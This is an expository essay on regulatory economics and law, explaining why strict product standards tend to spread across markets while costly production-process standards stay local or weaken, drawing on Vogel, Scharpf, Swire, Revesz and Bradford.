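# Why product standards spread upward while production-process standards stay local or weaken

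## Product rules, process rules and the claim that they spread differently

An exhaust limit for new cars is a product standard, a rule about the properties of the thing sold. It applies to every new car on sale in a country, wherever it was built. A limit on the solvent fumes from a car factory's paint shop is a process standard, a rule about how a manufacturer makes the thing, and it applies to the factory. Both kinds of standard usually contain a limit value, the number that emissions or contents may not exceed, and they can look much alike on paper.

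Product rules and process rules seem to spread differently. When a large, rich market tightens its product standards, other places often end up with similar ones. Strict process standards more often stay in the place that adopted them, and they may come under pressure even there. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) gave the best-known account of the upward movement. Fritz Scharpf's *Community and Autonomy* (2010), which reprints his essays from the 1990s, explained why costly rules on production should not be expected to spread in the same way. People now ask how rules for AI developers will spread, because much of what regulators want from these companies (testing before release, internal security, supervision of models that only staff use) concerns how they build and handle a model, and customers may not be able to detect it in the product.

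### Where the line runs

Lawyers drew the distinction before political scientists took it up. In *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness*, Richard Stewart (1993) counted limits on pesticide residues in food and taxes on lead in fuel as product measures. His process measures included limits on factory discharges into water, duties to restore mined land, and tradable permits for sulphur emissions from power stations. So the distinction covers taxes, permits and liability rules as well as limits.

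Many rules are easy to classify, but some rules about production also affect the product. Hygiene rules in a drug factory are process standards in form, since they tell the manufacturer how to clean equipment and handle ingredients. But a dirty production line can contaminate the tablets, so patients abroad and their governments have their own reason to care about it. Sick pay rules, in contrast, leave the product unchanged. Scharpf illustrated this kind of rule with a car that is the same whether or not its assemblers get paid sick leave, and with steel that is the same whether it comes from a clean or a dirty furnace.

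Some rules are process rules for one company and product rules for another. European rules on safety at work regulate production, yet employers meet many of them by buying machines with the safety features built in. For the machine's maker, the rule is in effect a product standard, and if every country had a different one, the maker would struggle to sell across borders. Labels can have a similar effect. A union label on a shirt, or Germany's Blue Angel mark for ecologically superior goods, attaches information about production to the product, so buyers who care can act on it. Scharpf conceded that not every European rule fits one class or the other. To predict how a rule will spread, it is probably safer to look at what a breach does to the product than at how the statute classifies the rule.

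### The claim in its 1990s form

If companies can move production to wherever it is cheapest, governments may engage in regulatory competition, changing their rules to attract or keep firms and capital. Critics of free trade agreements predicted that this would lead to a "race to the bottom", in which countries with lax rules become pollution havens by attracting polluting production, and strict countries loosen their rules to keep up. In the dispute over the North American Free Trade Agreement, for instance, environmental groups and unions warned that American industry would relocate to Mexico.

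The Delaware effect is the movement of rules toward those of the laxest place as governments compete for firms. The term comes from American company law. A corporation could take its charter, the legal document that creates it, from any state and then do business in all the others, and the states wanted the fees. New Jersey and then Delaware relaxed their requirements, and others followed. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis described the result in 1933 as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Writers later applied the idea to factories and pollution, and then to countries as well as American states. The analogy is loose because a company can change its state of incorporation with paperwork and leave its offices where they are, whereas a steelworks is expensive to move.

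Vogel calls the upward movement of standards toward the rules of a large, strict market the California effect. According to Vogel and Kagan's restatement of the argument in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002), exporters must meet such a market's standards to sell there. Once they have paid to do so, they would rather make one version of the product than two, and they gain an edge over rivals at home who have not yet adapted. They therefore have reason to support similar rules in their own country, often alongside environmental groups. The name comes from car exhaust rules, because federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the United States.

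That permission matters because, as Scharpf pointed out, California escaped competition between regulators rather than winning it. It could keep cars that failed its test out of its market. He called this an institutional condition, and international trade law reproduces it for many product standards. But when a government cannot justify a product rule under European law on grounds such as health, safety or the environment, it must admit goods that are lawful in the member state they come from, a duty called mutual recognition. A strict rule then still binds local producers but gives foreign ones no reason to change.

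Scharpf expected economic pressure to push process standards downward. A rule that raises the cost of production without improving the product puts the firms that obey it at a disadvantage, and within the European market a government could not use such a rule to keep out cheaper imports. He recognized that governments may resist this pressure if the rule is popular or adds little cost. He cited Vogel, who held that most environmental process rules raise production costs only marginally, and accepted that the record might therefore show no general race to the bottom in environmental regulation. He was much more worried about taxes on mobile capital.

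The two men disagreed less than the contrast drawn between them suggests. Vogel acknowledged in 1995 that the California effect does not extend to all environmental regulation, and Vogel and Kagan later wrote that it "may be largely limited to product regulation". The joint claim of the 1990s literature is therefore fairly modest. Market forces can push strict product standards outward under certain conditions, but no equivalent force does this for process standards, and the market pushes against process standards that are costly.

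Governments can also harmonise their standards by agreeing on a common rule or minimum. Stewart thought this inherently easier for products, because differing product standards obstruct trade and everyone who trades has some interest in removing the differences. Differing process standards do not obstruct trade, and a country with lax ones may want to keep its advantage. Harmonisation can still raise process standards, but it requires a political bargain that market forces do not produce.

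### Stricter is one question, better is another

The phrase "race to the bottom" describes a change in the law and also judges it to be bad. The lawyer Peter Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, found the clearest example in the debate over company charters. William Cary, who attacked Delaware in 1974, and Ralph Winter, who defended it, agreed that competition had made company law more lenient. Cary thought leniency let managers profit at shareholders' expense and called this a race to the bottom. Winter thought it raised the value of shares, and his side called the same change a race to the top.

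Swire's remedy was to ask separately whether rules become stricter or laxer and whether the result is desirable. Each of the four possible combinations has defenders or examples.

| | Desirable result | Undesirable result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules become stricter | The California effect, where cleaner air is worth what it costs | Towns that each refuse a waste site the region needs |
| Rules become laxer | Winter on company law; Richard Revesz on the environment | Cary on company law; Swire, often, on the environment |

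Revesz, a legal scholar, used economic models to argue that competition among American states lets each one choose its own balance of wages and clean air, so residents may prefer laxer rules. Swire objected that the models assume officials who can measure costs and benefits perfectly, pollution that stops at the state line, and governments that faithfully carry out their citizens' wishes. He also doubted that strict product standards are always as beneficial as they look, since domestic firms may back them mainly to hamper foreign rivals, and consumers then pay more.

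In the claim about product and process standards, "upward" means only that standards become stricter. A product standard that spreads upward can do more harm than good, and a poor country's choice to keep a lenient factory rule may be sensible given what it can afford. Scharpf himself thought that common European process rules set at the level of the richest members could destroy industries in the poorer ones.

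### Four things that can happen to a process standard

"Process standards do not spread" can describe several different histories, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A government may loosen the rule outright, as the Delaware effect predicts. Scharpf (1997), in *Balancing Positive and Negative Integration*, gave an example from social policy: France reduced employers' contributions to social insurance, while Germany and Sweden cut sick pay. He interpreted these changes as governments responding to one another, and warned that all of them could end up with less social protection and no better competitive position. The changes fit that interpretation but do not prove it, because by Scharpf's own account governments were also short of money at the time, which alone could have led them to cut sick pay.

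Governments may also neither loosen nor tighten a rule because they fear losing business, which is called regulatory chill. Swire's history of American child labour laws gives a nearly pure example. Northern industrial states were slow to restrict child labour because they feared that factories would move to the South, where it was still legal. Congress eventually set a federal minimum, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. Chill is hard to detect, because an observer has to know how strict the rule would have been without the fear. Vogel and Kagan raise this problem with some of the more encouraging evidence. The World Bank economist David Wheeler had found that the air in major cities of China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States improved during decades of growing trade. This is strong evidence against a general race to the bottom, but it doesn't show that voters got rules as strict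 as they wanted. Gareth Porter suspected that rapidly industrialising countries in particular were "stuck at the bottom", each afraid to enforce its rules before its neighbours did, although Vogel and Kagan note that he offered no systematic evidence.

In a third kind of history, one place has a strict rule, other places have different ones, and neither side influences the other. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked for California's influence beyond cars. They used data from 1977 to 1994 on what pollution control cost in each American state, and found that California played at best a minor role in changes elsewhere. Cost is an imperfect measure of how strict rules are, but the result is what one would expect if California's leadership on car exhausts did not carry over to pollution control in general. It is also not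 evidence of a race to the bottom, because a state that ignores California is not undercutting it.

Finally, a process standard may rise for reasons unrelated to competition for firms. Governments may sign a treaty, voters may grow richer and less tolerant of smoke, or a multinational may run all its plants to one standard. Campaigners can also matter. Vogel and Kagan cite David Sonnenfeld's research on pulp and paper mills in Southeast Asia, where social movements based mainly in northern Europe helped change how the mills produced. Foreign customers may influence even working conditions. Brian Greenhill and his co-authors report that a country's labour rights depend less on how much it trades than on the labour rights of the countries it trades with. Such findings rule out the strong claim that process standards never spread, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that the market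 treats the two kinds of standard differently.

### Four candidate explanations

If the difference is real, something has to produce it, and the literature offers four main candidates.

Buyers may be indifferent to how a product is made, since a driver benefits from safer brakes but not from a cleaner paint shop in another country. The harm may be local, falling mainly on people in the place that sets the rule, so outsiders have less reason to press for change than if it fell largely on them. Verification may be too difficult, because an inspector can test an imported car at home, but measuring a foreign factory's fumes requires access to the factory and its government's permission. And governments may lack the legal right to keep goods that break their rules out of their market. In the 1990s, trade law broadly gave them this right for product standards but not for process standards.

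For an ordinary factory rule, all four factors push in the same direction, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible. Their effects can be separated when one changes and the others do not. If verification is the obstacle, cheap and trustworthy inspection of foreign factories would let buyers and treaty partners hold producers to process standards with no change in trade law. If the obstacle is the lack of power to exclude goods, better inspection would achieve little until the law changed.

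## Theory: why rules on products can spread upward

Vogel's account of the California effect begins with the fact that a company can sell in a foreign market only if its product is legal there. Several more steps have to follow before the exporter's own government changes its law, and any of them can fail.

### From a foreign rule to a law at home

If a market with a strict standard is big enough, most foreign companies will meet the standard rather than give up their sales there. Many would then rather sell the strict version everywhere than keep making the old one for other countries, because making both means two designs, two sets of parts and a shorter production run of each.

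This changes the politics in the exporter's own country. In a passage that Swire quotes, Vogel describes consumer or environmental groups there first demanding the standard that local firms already meet abroad. The exporters are then more willing to accept such a law, since it would cost them little and burden rivals who sell only at home.

Political scientists call such an alliance one of "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they sell alcohol illegally when the shops are shut. Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and found that people from the regulated industries sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. He explained that regulation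 can protect firms from competition. He thought the pattern was very old, citing London's weavers, who secured a provision in Magna Carta that all cloth woven in the realm must match the London dimensions.

In Vogel's version, the environmentalists are the Baptists and certain regulated firms are the bootleggers. The alliance can form in the country that first adopts a strict rule as well as in the one that later follows. Domestic producers may favour a strict rule from the start because they expect to meet it more easily than foreign firms will. Swire puts more emphasis than Vogel on how companies that already sell a complying product in one place can hardly argue elsewhere that the standard is technically impossible or ruinously expensive. This helps campaigners even where no exporter supports them.

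The final step, a change in another country's law, often does not happen. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) applied Vogel's argument to the European Union and called the result the Brussels effect. She distinguishes a de facto version, in which companies follow European rules worldwide, from a de jure version, in which other governments adopt those rules as law. In her view, the de facto version is common but often does not lead to formal adoption. Much international business follows European rules for privacy, food safety and competition, while the United States keeps its own. Voluntary compliance binds only the companies that find it worthwhile. Those companies can stop complying if the strict market relaxes its rule, and rivals that don't export don't have to comply at all.

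### When one version is cheaper than two

Whether a company makes one version of a product or two depends on which costs less. In a hypothetical example, a car maker sells in a large market with strict exhaust limits and also sells 4 million cars a year in countries with lax ones. Running a second product line for the lax countries would cost it $500 million a year. Buyers there pay the same price for a car built to either standard.

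| Extra cost of building the strict car | Yearly cost of selling it in the lax markets too | Yearly cost of a second line | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $400 million | $500 million | Strict car everywhere |
| $125 | $500 million | $500 million | No difference |
| $200 | $800 million | $500 million | Two versions |

In general, the company sells the strict version everywhere if

*c* × *q* < *F*,

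where *c* is the extra cost per unit of meeting the strict standard, *q* is the number of units it sells in lax markets, and *F* is the cost of keeping a separate line for those markets. Only costs that rise with each extra car belong in *c*. The company has to pay for designing the strict car anyway if it wants to sell in the strict market.

The size of the strict market affects whether a company serves that market at all, but it is not part of this condition. Large sales in lax markets make splitting production more attractive. At $100 a car, a manufacturer that sells 6 million cars in lax markets would have to pay $600 million to build them all to the strict standard, so it would run two lines, although its smaller competitor would not. The same rule can therefore spread to all of one company's products but not to all of another's.

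The comparison also affects whether the company supports strict laws. If the strict version costs an extra $100 a car, the company already sells it at home, so a strict law there adds nothing to its costs and raises those of rivals who still sell the cheaper car. If the strict version costs an extra $200, the company runs two lines. Strict laws in all its lax markets would then add $800 million a year to its costs and save the $500 million it spends on the second line, leaving it $300 million a year worse off. It would probably oppose the laws unless it gained more than that from the damage to its rivals.

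Bradford generalised this condition as non-divisibility. A company's production or conduct is non-divisible if keeping different standards in different markets is illegal, technically impossible or too expensive. The car example covers only the last case. In the other two, spending more would not let the company keep separate standards. For instance, two companies cannot merge in America and remain separate in Europe, so a European veto stops the merger everywhere. This is one reason Bradford thinks the effect extends beyond the properties of physical goods to areas such as competition law and privacy.

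The cost of a second line may also influence governments directly. *Harmonization...What Else?*, by Maggi and Mrázová, models countries that prefer different product standards and firms that pay a fixed cost to serve markets with different rules. In the model, governments can arrive at the same standard without any agreement. This uniformity may be inefficient, in which case a treaty might do more good by helping countries keep their rules different. The result is theoretical, but it supports Swire's warning that a standard can spread without being the best one for the places that adopt it.

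### Keeping goods out and vouching for them

Scharpf accepted that product standards often rise when markets open. In a 1997 essay, he attributed this to two separate mechanisms, only one of which is competition between governments.

He took the competitive one from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the "market for lemons" (American slang for bad cars). Only the seller of a used car knows whether it is any good, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality, and buyers then offer even less. Good cars may disappear from the market even though buyers would pay for them. One remedy is certification by a third party that buyers trust. Early in the twentieth century, many American colleges submitted to private certification to show students and their parents that a more expensive education was also a better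 one.

Government regulation can do the same job for a whole industry. If buyers know that one country inspects its producers strictly, those producers can win customers, and other governments may raise their own standards to protect their firms. Scharpf thought this explained part of what happened in banking. In 1988 a group of central banks agreed in Basel on capital requirements, the minimum cushion that banks must hold against losses. Governments outside the group then tightened their own rules, because their banks would otherwise have been at a disadvantage when borrowing from other banks. But Scharpf attributed the original agreement to American pressure and coalition-building rather than to competition.

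He argued that certification cannot explain the case of cars either. California had no large car makers that could have profited from a reputation for clean engines. A self-interested driver also gains almost nothing from buying a cleaner car, because one car's exhaust makes no noticeable difference to the air its owner breathes. A certificate is useful when buyers want a quality they cannot see, but car buyers had little private reason to want cleaner engines, so the strict rule gave no producer a selling point that others had to match.

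Strict product rules can spread when a government can keep noncompliant products out of a market too attractive for manufacturers to abandon. Scharpf added that car makers mind a strict rule less if their customers are not very sensitive to price, because the companies can then pass on the cost.

He therefore did not count the California effect as regulatory competition. A car maker cannot escape an exhaust limit by moving its factory to Nevada, because the limit applies to every car sold in California, so the state risks little by being strict. Other states face upward pressure because manufacturers want to avoid making several versions of a car.

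Certification requires buyers who care about a quality and trust the government that vouches for it, but no barrier at the border. It may break down when goods made under many national rules compete in one market, because buyers who cannot judge the products may be no better at judging the rules. Exclusion works even if buyers are indifferent, provided the government can keep non-complying goods out in practice as well as in law. Swire pointed out that small states such as Delaware, whose residents can easily shop across the border, would find this difficult. Exclusion is also harder when the regulated goods can serve a market without entering it. If California had required oil tankers to have double hulls before Congress did so in 1990, shippers could have delivered the oil through other states.

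Bradford similarly expects strict rules on consumer markets to spread more readily than strict rules on finance. Consumers will not leave Europe to avoid a rule on food or chemicals, so a company that wants to sell to them has to comply. But capital can move elsewhere to avoid strict financial rules.

### Bargaining over a common rule

The power to exclude goods also gives governments a reason to negotiate. If each government may keep out goods that break its own rules, companies face a divided market until governments agree on common rules. *A New Social Contract?* (Scharpf 1996) assumes that governments judge a proposed European rule by how well it fits their administrative routines, how it affects their industries and jobs, and what their voters demand. It then models the negotiation over product standards as a simplified game between rich and poor countries.

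Rich countries want a high common standard, while poor countries want a lower one to avoid imposing the cost of the high standard on their own consumers. But both want a single market, and no agreement is the worst result for either. The payoffs below range from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| | Rich countries choose the high standard | Rich countries choose the low standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor countries choose the high standard** | Rich 3, poor 2 | No agreement: 1 each |
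| **Poor countries choose the low standard** | No agreement: 1 each | Rich 2, poor 3 |

Game theorists call this a Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who prefer different outings but would rather go to either one together than be apart. Once both sides have settled on a standard, neither gains by abandoning it alone. The difficulty is agreeing on which one to adopt. The negotiations over bank capital were partly like this. Germany and Switzerland would have welcomed an agreement based on their own type of requirement, but at first they would not consider an American proposal that served the same purpose in a different way.

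These payoffs do not favour the high standard. Scharpf attributed Europe's fairly strict product rules to the European treaty, which let a government introduce stricter national rules even after the others had agreed on a common one. A low common standard would not reliably open rich countries' markets, because those countries could still apply a higher one to imports. Poor countries that wanted access for their exporters therefore had good reason to accept the high standard, even though they preferred the low one.

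The game also helps to explain why governments gave up their vetoes over most product standards in the Single European Act, a treaty reform of the 1980s. Each government preferred agreement to deadlock, so it could accept being outvoted now and then. Governments also made progress easier by delegating technical details to the European Commission, which worked with committees of national experts. Proposals on food had previously been stuck in endless disputes over such details. But European countries never agreed on some product standards, such as a common electrical plug. Every household already owned equipment that fitted the national socket, so the cost of switching probably made adopting another country's design worse than no agreement. In that case, governments lack the shared interest in agreement on which the game depends.

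Jonathan Golub's research, which Vogel and Kagan summarise, fits the prediction. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark adopted strict product standards that made it hard for goods from less strict European Union members to enter their markets. The EU often responded with common standards close to those of the strict countries, including for car emissions and energy efficiency. Vogel and Kagan point out that a political institution set these common standards. They reserve the term "California effect" for upward movement that market forces produce without such an institution.

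Governments that share an interest in agreement may still agree on a lax standard. Maggi and Ossa (2023), in *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, modelled negotiations in which producers lobby their governments. Producers in different countries tend to want the same thing on product standards, because a looser standard in one country lowers costs for every firm that sells there, foreign or domestic. The model predicts that if the lobbies are strong enough, governments will agree on standards that are too lax. Scharpf's game leaves this possibility out because it assumes that rich countries prefer high standards. Maggi and Ossa's model also conflicts with the Baptists and bootleggers account, in which at least some firms want a stricter rule because it hurts their rivals. Which account fits a particular negotiation probably depends on whether a stricter rule would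 raise some producers' costs much more than others'.

### Four conditions, and large markets that prefer lax rules

Vogel and Kagan draw four conditions from the research that followed *Trading Up*. The California effect is most likely when:

- the standard concerns a product rather than a production process;
- the strict country's market is large relative to that of the country that might follow;
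- the cost of changing the rule is low relative to the benefit of access to the strict market;
- the follower's main export market is significantly stricter than the follower itself.

The conditions about market size and cost come from Sebastian Princen's work on trade disputes between Europe and North America. He found, for example, that the United States kept its rules on hormones in beef despite losing an important export market, and later attributed this partly to the high cost of meeting the European standard. The condition about export markets comes from George Hoberg and his co-authors, who studied Canada. Canada tightened its car emission standards as California and the United States tightened theirs. Hoberg thought Canada was lucky to have the United States as its neighbour. Only 3 percent of Canada's exports went to Mexico at the time, and he expected that the pressure on Canadian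 rules would have been quite different if the figure had been 80 percent.

Vogel and Kagan's list is useful for prediction but weaker as an explanation. One of its four conditions is that the standard concerns a product, but this is part of the pattern that needs explaining, so it cannot also be the cause. The list omits the legal right to exclude goods, which Princen put first among his own factors and Scharpf considered the most important. It also omits the company's choice between making one version of a product and making two. A country can meet all four conditions and still keep its lax rule if its exporters can cheaply make a separate version for the strict market.

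Vogel and Kagan report two further problems that the political scientist Miles Kahler raised in *Modeling races to the bottom*. One is that the savings from operating under similar rules everywhere must exceed the production costs the strict rule adds. Kahler suggested that environmental regulation in rich countries may meet this condition but that taxation probably does not.

Kahler's other, more fundamental objection is that Vogel's mechanism spreads the preferences of a large market, so it produces stricter rules only if that market prefers them. That is a reasonable assumption for environmental and consumer protection, which richer countries tend to regulate more heavily. But in finance and telecommunications, Kahler argued, a rich country such as the United States may prefer lax rules, partly because its own firms have political influence, and those rules may spread to other countries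 instead.

Lax rules cannot spread in quite the same way as strict ones. A product that meets a strict standard is usually legal in a lax market too, so a lax rule abroad does not force exporters to change anything. Pressure to loosen rules has to come from elsewhere, such as firms that threaten to relocate or domestic companies that complain about cheaper foreign competitors. One would expect this pressure to be strongest in finance, because capital moves easily.

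The evidence from finance is mixed. In an essay for Vogel and Kagan's volume, Beth Simmons examined four areas of capital market regulation and found no race to the bottom in any of them. When a dominant financial centre tightened its rules on bank capital or on the accounts of companies selling shares to the public, other countries had reason to follow, because strict rules helped them attract capital. But they had no incentive to copy rules against money laundering and might even profit from not doing so, so the dominant centres had to press them to adopt these rules through international institutions.

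## Theory: why costly rules on production stay local or come under pressure

Scharpf used his example of steel to explain why the forces that raise product standards do little for most process standards. Steel is the same whether or not the furnace has expensive emission controls. A builder gets nothing extra for paying the clean producer's higher price, so a reputation for clean furnaces wins few customers. A government inside the European market also cannot keep out the dirty producer's steel. The treaty lets it exclude goods that endanger health, for instance, but steel from a dirty furnace is as safe to use as any other. World trade rules are a little looser because they allow countries to protect threatened industries and act against some forms of dumping, but those exceptions do not apply between members of the European Union.

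Swire considered what would happen if a government tried to exclude such goods anyway. Suppose Nevada lets its car factories pollute, and California responds with a tariff equal to what the factories save. To set the tariff, California would have to measure smoke in Nevada, which would require Nevada's permission. California's own car makers would press for a tariff higher than the real saving. The courts would also probably strike down the tariff, because the American constitution limits a state's power to discriminate against goods from other states. Even if the law changed to allow the tariff, the problems with measurement and lobbying would remain.

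### The trap between governments

A strict process standard therefore raises costs for domestic producers but not for their foreign rivals. Scharpf thought this put governments in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Holzinger's *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response* (2003) ranks the outcomes for two countries from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

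| | Country B strict | Country B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A strict** | 3 each | A 1, B 4 |
| **Country A lax** | A 4, B 1 | 2 each |

She derives the ranking from three quantities. Let *b* be the value to a country of one more unit of pollution control, *c* the cost of that unit, and *e* what the country's industry loses to foreign competitors when its standard is the stricter of the two. A country acting alone tightens its standard only if

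*b* − *c* > *e*.

If both countries tighten together, neither loses business to the other, so *e* no longer applies. In Holzinger's model, pollution crosses borders, so each country also benefits from the other's controls and gains 2*b* − *c*. Suppose *b* is 5, *c* is 4 and *e* is 3. A country that tightens alone gains 1 but loses 3 in business, so it stays lax, even though each country would gain 6 if both tightened. If the harm were purely local, each would gain only 1 if both tightened, and neither would tighten alone.

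The trap can also weaken standards that are already strict. In Swire's illustration, two identical states start with the standard that is best for their residents, a 7 on a ten-point scale. One loosens its standard to attract factories, the other follows to win them back, and both end up at 4 with as many factories as before and dirtier air. Scharpf feared a similar spiral in Europe.

Scharpf's historical model was child labour in the United States in the early twentieth century. The Supreme Court did not let a state ban or tax goods that children had made in a neighbouring state. A state that restricted child labour therefore raised its own manufacturers' costs and still had to admit the competing goods. Scharpf wrote that this prevented every state from acting, which seems too strong. States were slow to act, but Swire reports that they passed a number of child labour laws, largely on moral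 grounds. The case is therefore better evidence that competition between states delays regulation than that it makes standards fall progressively lower.

The federal minimum that eventually solved the problem became possible after 1937, when the Supreme Court began to accept much wider federal regulation of the economy. Congress could then bind the Southern states without needing each state's consent.

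### Why poorer countries may refuse a common rule

European governments can also make binding rules for one another, which should free them from the dilemma, but Scharpf argued that differences in wealth stand in the way. In 1993 an hour of industrial labour cost 204 Swedish kronor in Germany, 56 in Greece and 33 in Portugal, according to the Swedish employers' association. Greek and Portuguese firms were on average much less productive, so they needed lower costs to compete.

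If common rules raised their environmental and social costs to the German level, many of these firms would fail. A weaker currency might save them, but it would make imports more expensive and consumers poorer. Countries in a monetary union could not devalue, and Scharpf expected the kind of industrial collapse that East Germany suffered when it adopted West German rules and the West German currency. West Germany paid for much of the damage there, but he did not expect the European Union's rich members to do the same for its poor ones.

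He represented the negotiation as a second game, with payoffs from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| | Rich countries choose the high standard | Rich countries choose the low standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor countries choose the high standard** | Rich 3, poor 1 | No agreement: rich 2, poor 3 |
| **Poor countries choose the low standard** | No agreement: rich 2, poor 3 | Rich 1, poor 2 |

Poor countries would rather have no agreement than a low common standard, because a binding low standard would free their more productive rivals in rich countries from expensive rules. Rich countries like a low common standard least. They hold out for the high standard while poor countries hold out for the low one, so every country keeps the rule it has. No agreement was the worst result for everyone in the negotiation over product standards, but here it is the best result for poor countries, and they have the votes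 to secure it. Even after the European Union allowed majority voting on many environmental measures, any five of the six members with the lowest labour costs could block a proposal.

Governments can sometimes overcome the deadlock. Scharpf noted that rich countries might compensate poor ones if the affected industry is small in the poor countries, and that some governments may accept demanding rules because they do not intend to enforce them strictly. Agreement also depends on the form of the rule. A limit on pollution in the air mainly affects industrialised areas, where the air is already dirty, whereas a limit on emissions from each chimney costs a poor country's factories as much as a rich one's. The European Commission's move from chimney limits towards air-quality limits, which Britain favoured, therefore made agreement somewhat easier.

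Governments can also agree on minimum standards that poor countries can just afford and let others set stricter ones. Scharpf considered this only a partial solution, since the stricter countries still compete with those at the minimum. Neumayer (2001), in *Do countries fail to raise environmental standards?*, makes the same objection but thinks a steadily rising minimum could work, because strict countries could then trust the others to catch up.

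### The argument that competition gets local rules right

*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) presents a model in which governments do not end up with laxer rules than their citizens should want, contrary to what the prisoner's dilemma implies. Localities compete for capital that can move freely. Workers cannot move, are all alike and all have jobs, and their wages rise when more capital arrives. Each locality sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution, and the pollution harms only its own residents.

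Competition between localities drives the tax on capital down to the cost of the public services that the capital uses. Each locality then tightens its pollution limit until a further step would cost residents more in wages than the cleaner air is worth to them. Suppose the first step costs each resident $200 a year and brings an improvement worth $250, while the next costs $300 and brings one worth $180. The locality takes only the first step, which is also the best choice for the country as a whole. The lost wages reflect a real loss of output, so a locality would not gain by loosening its limit to undercut its neighbours.

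Revesz made this model central to his case against federal minimum standards. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997), he compares a state to a shopkeeper who sells firms the right to locate there, at a price that includes taxes and the cost of obeying the state's rules. He argues that if competition between sellers of other goods is beneficial, those who think competition between states is harmful should explain the difference.

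He concedes that the result can fail in either direction. A state that taxes capital for revenue loses money whenever a factory leaves. If that loss came to $80 per resident in the example above, the first step would cost $280 for air worth $250, and the state would refuse it. The step would still be worth taking for the country as a whole, since the factory would pay its taxes elsewhere. A state that subsidises capital saves money when a factory leaves, so its pollution rule may be too strict. Many governments tax some firms and subsidise others, which makes the overall error hard to predict.

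Revesz also doubts that a federal rule would end a race to the bottom, if one existed. If a state with lax pollution rules and strict worker-safety rules competes with a state that has the opposite mix, a strict federal pollution rule raises costs only in the first state, which may then loosen its safety rules to keep its factories. The federal government could prevent this entirely only by taking control of all state rules and taxes. This is a serious objection to setting federal process standards one at a time, although the shift could still be worthwhile if the pollution did more harm than the loss of safety.

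Swire replies mainly by pointing out what the model omits, starting with the difficulty of measurement. To find the efficient rule, officials must know how many factories a looser limit would attract, how much wages would rise, how much pollution would increase, and how residents weigh wages against pollution. Officials make most decisions in environmental law without this knowledge, so even a conscientious state could get the rule badly wrong, and its critics could not easily prove it.

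The model fails more clearly when pollution crosses a border, because the polluting state keeps the jobs while people in other places breathe the smoke. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) calls this a compelling reason for federal action, but argues that the Clean Air Act made the problem worse. Because the act set limits for the air within each state, it gave states a reason to encourage tall chimneys that sent pollution elsewhere. The United States had two chimneys over 500 feet high in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

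Swire gives most weight to interest groups. A pollution rule may cost a few firms a great deal, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone who breathes the air. The firms have more reason to lobby, and officials can favour them more safely when the public cannot judge the result. Revesz answers that the same firms also lobby in Washington, and that a state that undervalues clean air would do so even if no factory could move. Both points are fair, but a firm that can move can threaten to leave more credibly over a state rule than over a nationwide one.

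Neither Revesz's account nor Swire's includes a mechanism that would spread a strict process standard from one place to another. Revesz holds that each place settles on the rule that suits it, which would leave it no reason to copy a stricter neighbour, while Swire holds that many of these rules are too lax.

### When a steelworks would move

The pressure depends on how much the rule costs and how hard it is to escape. For a hypothetical steelworks that makes 2 million tonnes a year, moving production to a country without the rule would cost the equivalent of $60 million a year, with the expense of the new plant spread over its life.

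| Cost of the rule per tonne | Yearly cost of complying | Yearly cost of moving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $40 million | $60 million | Stay |
| $30 | $60 million | $60 million | No difference |
| $40 | $80 million | $60 million | Move |

Whether the plant moves depends on the difference in cost between the two countries' rules. If the other country's rule costs $15 a tonne, moving saves only $25 of the $40, or $50 million a year, and the plant stays. A common minimum can therefore protect a stricter rule even when the minimum is set well below that rule, which makes minimum standards more useful than Neumayer's objection implies.

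A plant that stays may still lose orders to cheaper rivals. Even the $20 rule may send new investment abroad, because a company choosing a site for a new steelworks has no old one to abandon.

For most industries, though, the costs seem small. According to a later article by Vogel, summarised in Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* (2011), only a handful of industries have faced stricter rules costly enough to make rich countries choose between competitiveness and environmental protection. By Scharpf's conservative estimate in 1997, more than half of the jobs in modern economies were in businesses that served local customers and had no foreign rivals.

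Voters may also insist on a rule that does lead to job losses. Scharpf pointed out that governments ban some activities, such as gambling or drug dealing, to get rid of them, and keep some environmental rules knowing that certain kinds of production will leave. Unlike a tax, which fails if it drives away what it taxes, a rule against local smoke still achieves its purpose for residents if the polluting factory closes. This reasoning does not hold for cross-border harm. If a steelworks moves abroad to escape a limit on carbon dioxide, the move does not help the climate, and the country loses the plant.

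### Rules that stall

Governments set rules without knowing exactly what leaving would cost a company. The owner of the imaginary steelworks would gain by threatening to move over the $20 rule as well as the $40 one, and officials who cannot check the $60 million figure may believe the threat. The likely result is regulatory chill, in which governments hold back from stricter rules for fear that companies will leave. *Stuck In the Mud?* (Zarsky 1997) proposes that, without effective international cooperation, global competition mainly slows the improvement of environmental policy. On this view, standards may rise for decades, but too slowly.

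Neumayer expects chill to be worst for harms such as climate change, because a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with the whole world but bears any loss of capital alone. He relies on case histories because chill is hard to detect statistically.

His clearest example is a tax on energy and carbon dioxide that the European Commission proposed in 1992. The proposal made the tax conditional on similar measures in other rich countries, and eight years later it had still not become law. Sweden taxed energy and carbon dioxide, but exempted manufacturers from half of the tax and did not tax their electricity. In the United States, industry groups that warned of lost competitiveness helped defeat President Clinton's proposed energy tax.

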